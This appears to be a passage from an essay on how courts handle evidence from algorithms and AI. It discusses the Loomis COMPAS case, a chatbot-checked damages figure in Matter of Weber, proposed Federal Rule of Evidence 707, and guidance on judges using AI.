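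The sentencing judge had also explained that other factors supported the score. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* (2016), a statement from equivant, the maker of COMPAS, stresses that the score therefore did not determine the sentence. The court barred judges from using scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges may consider a score alongside other evidence, for example when deciding whether a defendant could live safely under supervision, but it can't be the deciding factor.

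The court also required reports with COMPAS scores to warn judges that:

- the company keeps the calculation secret
- the scores describe groups and cannot identify a particular person who will reoffend
- nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's population
- some studies had questioned whether it rates minority offenders as higher risk disproportionately often
- the program needs regular monitoring and adjustment as populations change

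Freeman argues in *Algorithmic Injustice* (2016) that the court failed to protect due process. A 2017 case comment in the *Harvard Law Review* focused on the warnings, which don't indicate how serious each problem is, and doubted that judges could evaluate the program themselves.

This criticism seems right. Suppose a defendant scores 8 out of 10 and the judge reads that nobody has tested the program in Wisconsin. She still doesn't know whether a properly tested program would have given him a 5 or a 9. Any adjustment she makes to the score is a guess, and the warning has no effect if she makes none. A local study showing that 40% of people with an 8 went on to reoffend would be far more useful to her, even if the formula stayed secret.

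The justices had trouble understanding the program too. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers.

### A chatbot's damages figure

In New York, Owen Weber accused his aunt, who managed a trust for him, of keeping a house in the Bahamas too long. His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what the trust would have earned if it had sold the house in 2004 and put $250,000 into an index fund. Ranson used Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot, to cross-check his calculations.

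Ranson could not recall what he had typed into Copilot, which sources it had used, or how it had arrived at its answers. He was adamant that people in his field generally accept such tools, but could not name a publication that said so.

In *Matter of Weber*, the judge describes asking Copilot on three court computers what $250,000 in the same fund would have grown to by January 2021 (Schopf, 2024). It answered $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. The answers differ by only about 0.3%, which would hardly affect the damages, but a fixed calculation should give the same result every time.

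Schopf also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and it recommended that experts verify them. He took this as a sign that its developers recognised the need for human supervision. This reply is much weaker evidence than the three calculations, because a chatbot could give the same one whether its figures were right or wrong.

The judge held that lawyers must disclose the use of AI before they introduce AI-generated evidence, and that the evidence should be subject to a *Frye* hearing, where the court asks whether experts in the relevant field generally accept the method. The court decides how extensive the hearing should be.

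The AI ruling did not decide the case. Schopf had already rejected Ranson's damages figures for reasons unrelated to AI. The figures covered a period that began more than three years before the trust owned the house, and the supplemental report left out the $485,000 from the house's sale in 2022. He also found that the aunt had not breached her duty. Still, the opinion is a clear warning to lawyers about what a court may ask.

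Goldman, in *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, sees no need for a special rule on AI because experts already have to show their work, whether they use a chatbot or a spreadsheet. That is a good general principle, but it is harder to follow with a chatbot. The other side can inspect a spreadsheet's formula and get the same figure, while a chatbot may produce a different one even from the exact same prompt.

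Experts have continued to run into trouble over their use of AI. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (2026) reports on one who used ChatGPT to help create his report in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit.

### What makes expert evidence reliable

Under Rule 702, the party that offers an expert must show that four things are more likely than not:

1. The expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury.
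2. The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. The expert has applied those methods reliably to the facts of the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed questions that help a judge assess a method: whether anyone has tested it, whether other experts have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. New York instead follows the older *Frye* standard, which requires only general acceptance.

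A closed system can pass either test. Schopf contrasts Copilot with DNA software that New York's highest court accepted in *People v. Wakefield* (2022). The developer had kept the source code secret, but the court had evidence that the method worked, because experts had explained the software's formulas and processes at a full hearing and presented peer-reviewed articles.

Schopf had no evidence that Copilot was reliable, either in general or for this calculation. A published error rate for chatbots on investment calculations would have helped, but Ranson would still have needed to show what he had asked Copilot and that he had included fees and taxes.

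### When no expert testifies

Suppose a company's bookkeeper runs a fraud detector on its invoices and testifies that the program identified 40 of them as forgeries. If a forensic accountant presented that conclusion, Rule 702 would require him to show that the method is reliable. The bookkeeper presents the same conclusion but isn't offering an expert opinion of her own, so it is unclear whether the rule applies to her.

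The committee that advises the federal judiciary on evidence rules proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The first version, which UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* reproduces, applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert. It covered only output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, and exempted basic scientific instruments.

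The committee published this draft for comment in August 2025, held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows, Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* explains that the college supports the draft because parties should not be able to use AI to avoid the safeguards that apply to human experts. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that the problem already exists, especially in criminal cases.

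The American Bar Association called the proposed federal evidence rule for AI redundant because existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation warned in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the wording would probably encourage unreliable evidence. One worry was that a special rule for output offered without an expert would encourage parties to stop hiring experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

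Roth's argument is more convincing, provided judges apply the four requirements strictly. The objection to the term "machine-generated" was stronger. Most commenters thought it covered too much, and the committee replaced it with "artificial intelligence".

Under the revised draft in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), a party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

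The draft's explanatory note says that when nobody can explain a system, the judge should usually find that the party offering its output has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by establishing a low error rate, for example through validation studies. The note attributes the problem to machines that have learned to program themselves. That describes most current models poorly, since they are opaque because of their complexity, but the proposed solution doesn't depend on that description.

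### Where the proposal stands

Rule 707 is not in force. In May 2026, the committee decided to consult technology experts at its autumn meeting before seeking comments on the revised draft. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that any version was more than three years from taking effect. By autumn, officials were "inching toward mothballing" their AI rules, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

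The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would instead extend the rule against hearsay to AI statements. That rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what someone else said out of court to prove that it is true. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces his abstract, which points out that no rule directly prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. If AI statements counted as hearsay, a judge would exclude that testimony unless an exception applied.

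The rulemakers doubt that hearsay law fits a program's output. Its usual remedy is to cross-examine the speaker in court, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin's approach would handle the police officer's chatbot well, because it would exclude the chatbot's answer by default. For a specialised tool with good test results, the reliability requirements seem more useful.

### An accurate system can still be wrong about one person

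Suppose a tax authority uses a closed system to estimate restaurants' sales from their purchases. In a test on 1,000 restaurants with known sales, the estimate is within 5% of the true figure for 950 of them. This is good evidence that the method works in general.

The owner of a seasonal restaurant may still have reason to object. If 100 of the test restaurants were seasonal and accounted for 30 of the 50 bad estimates, the error rate for restaurants like hers is 30%, compared with about 2% for the other 900. The revised Rule 707 addresses this problem. Under its note, judges should ask whether the training data represent the population in the case and whether the tests involved similar circumstances.

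The system may also make errors that no test reveals. Suppose a freezer failed and the owner threw away $30,000 of meat. If the system estimates sales as three times food purchases, it adds $90,000 of sales that never happened. She has the repair bill to prove the loss, but to contest the estimate, she needs to be told at least that it depends on her purchases. Otherwise, she won't know that the bill matters.

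Letting her expert rerun the system without the spoiled meat would be more useful than giving her the source code, which would probably not help. Such a test would be much like the what-if questions that Huang and Grote propose. The note on Rule 707 is a step in this direction, with questions about whether opponents and independent evaluators have access to the system, and whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why it works.

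Loomis had neither protection, because the company withheld the calculation and nobody had tested the program on Wisconsin's population. Rule 707 would not have helped him even if Wisconsin had adopted it, because the rules of evidence generally don't apply at sentencing. This exemption is hard to defend when a judge may be deciding how many years someone spends in prison.

### When the judge uses the system

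A judge who asks a chatbot for help with the law can treat its answer as Judge Hutcheson treated his hunch, and write an opinion whose reasons do not depend on it. The parties can read those reasons and appeal.

Questions about the facts are more dangerous, because the parties may never see the answer. The American Bar Association's model code of judicial conduct forbids judges to investigate the facts of a case on their own, and asking a chatbot about them seems to break that rule. Schopf's calculations in *Weber* mainly tested the tool, and he published the results. A judge who wants to run such a test would do better to run it at the hearing, where both sides can challenge the prompt.

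The EU's AI Act regulates the tools themselves, and classifies a system as high-risk if it is intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. Purely administrative uses, such as removing names from published judgments, fall outside this category. Under the Act's preamble, AI may support judges, but a human must make the final decision.

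Suppliers of high-risk systems must state how accurate the systems are and design them so that users can interpret the output, override it and use it appropriately. These duties, which are due to start in December 2027, don't require a judge to be able to follow every calculation. They may not apply when a judge types a question into an ordinary chatbot, because whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on what its supplier intended it for.

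The October 2025 version of the guidance for judges in England and Wales deals with ordinary chatbots. It accepts their use for tasks such as summarising long texts, if the judge checks the summary, but does not recommend them for legal analysis or for research that produces new information the judge can't verify independently. Judges are personally responsible for everything issued in their name, but they generally don't have to disclose the preparatory work behind a judgment. That makes sense for legal research the judge has verified, but it would be a poor rule for a machine's assessment of a witness's honesty, because the losing side could not respond to an assessment that was never disclosed.

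On 24 November 2026, the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced an 18-member committee to develop safeguards and ethical standards for AI in the state's courts and to recommend training for judges and staff.
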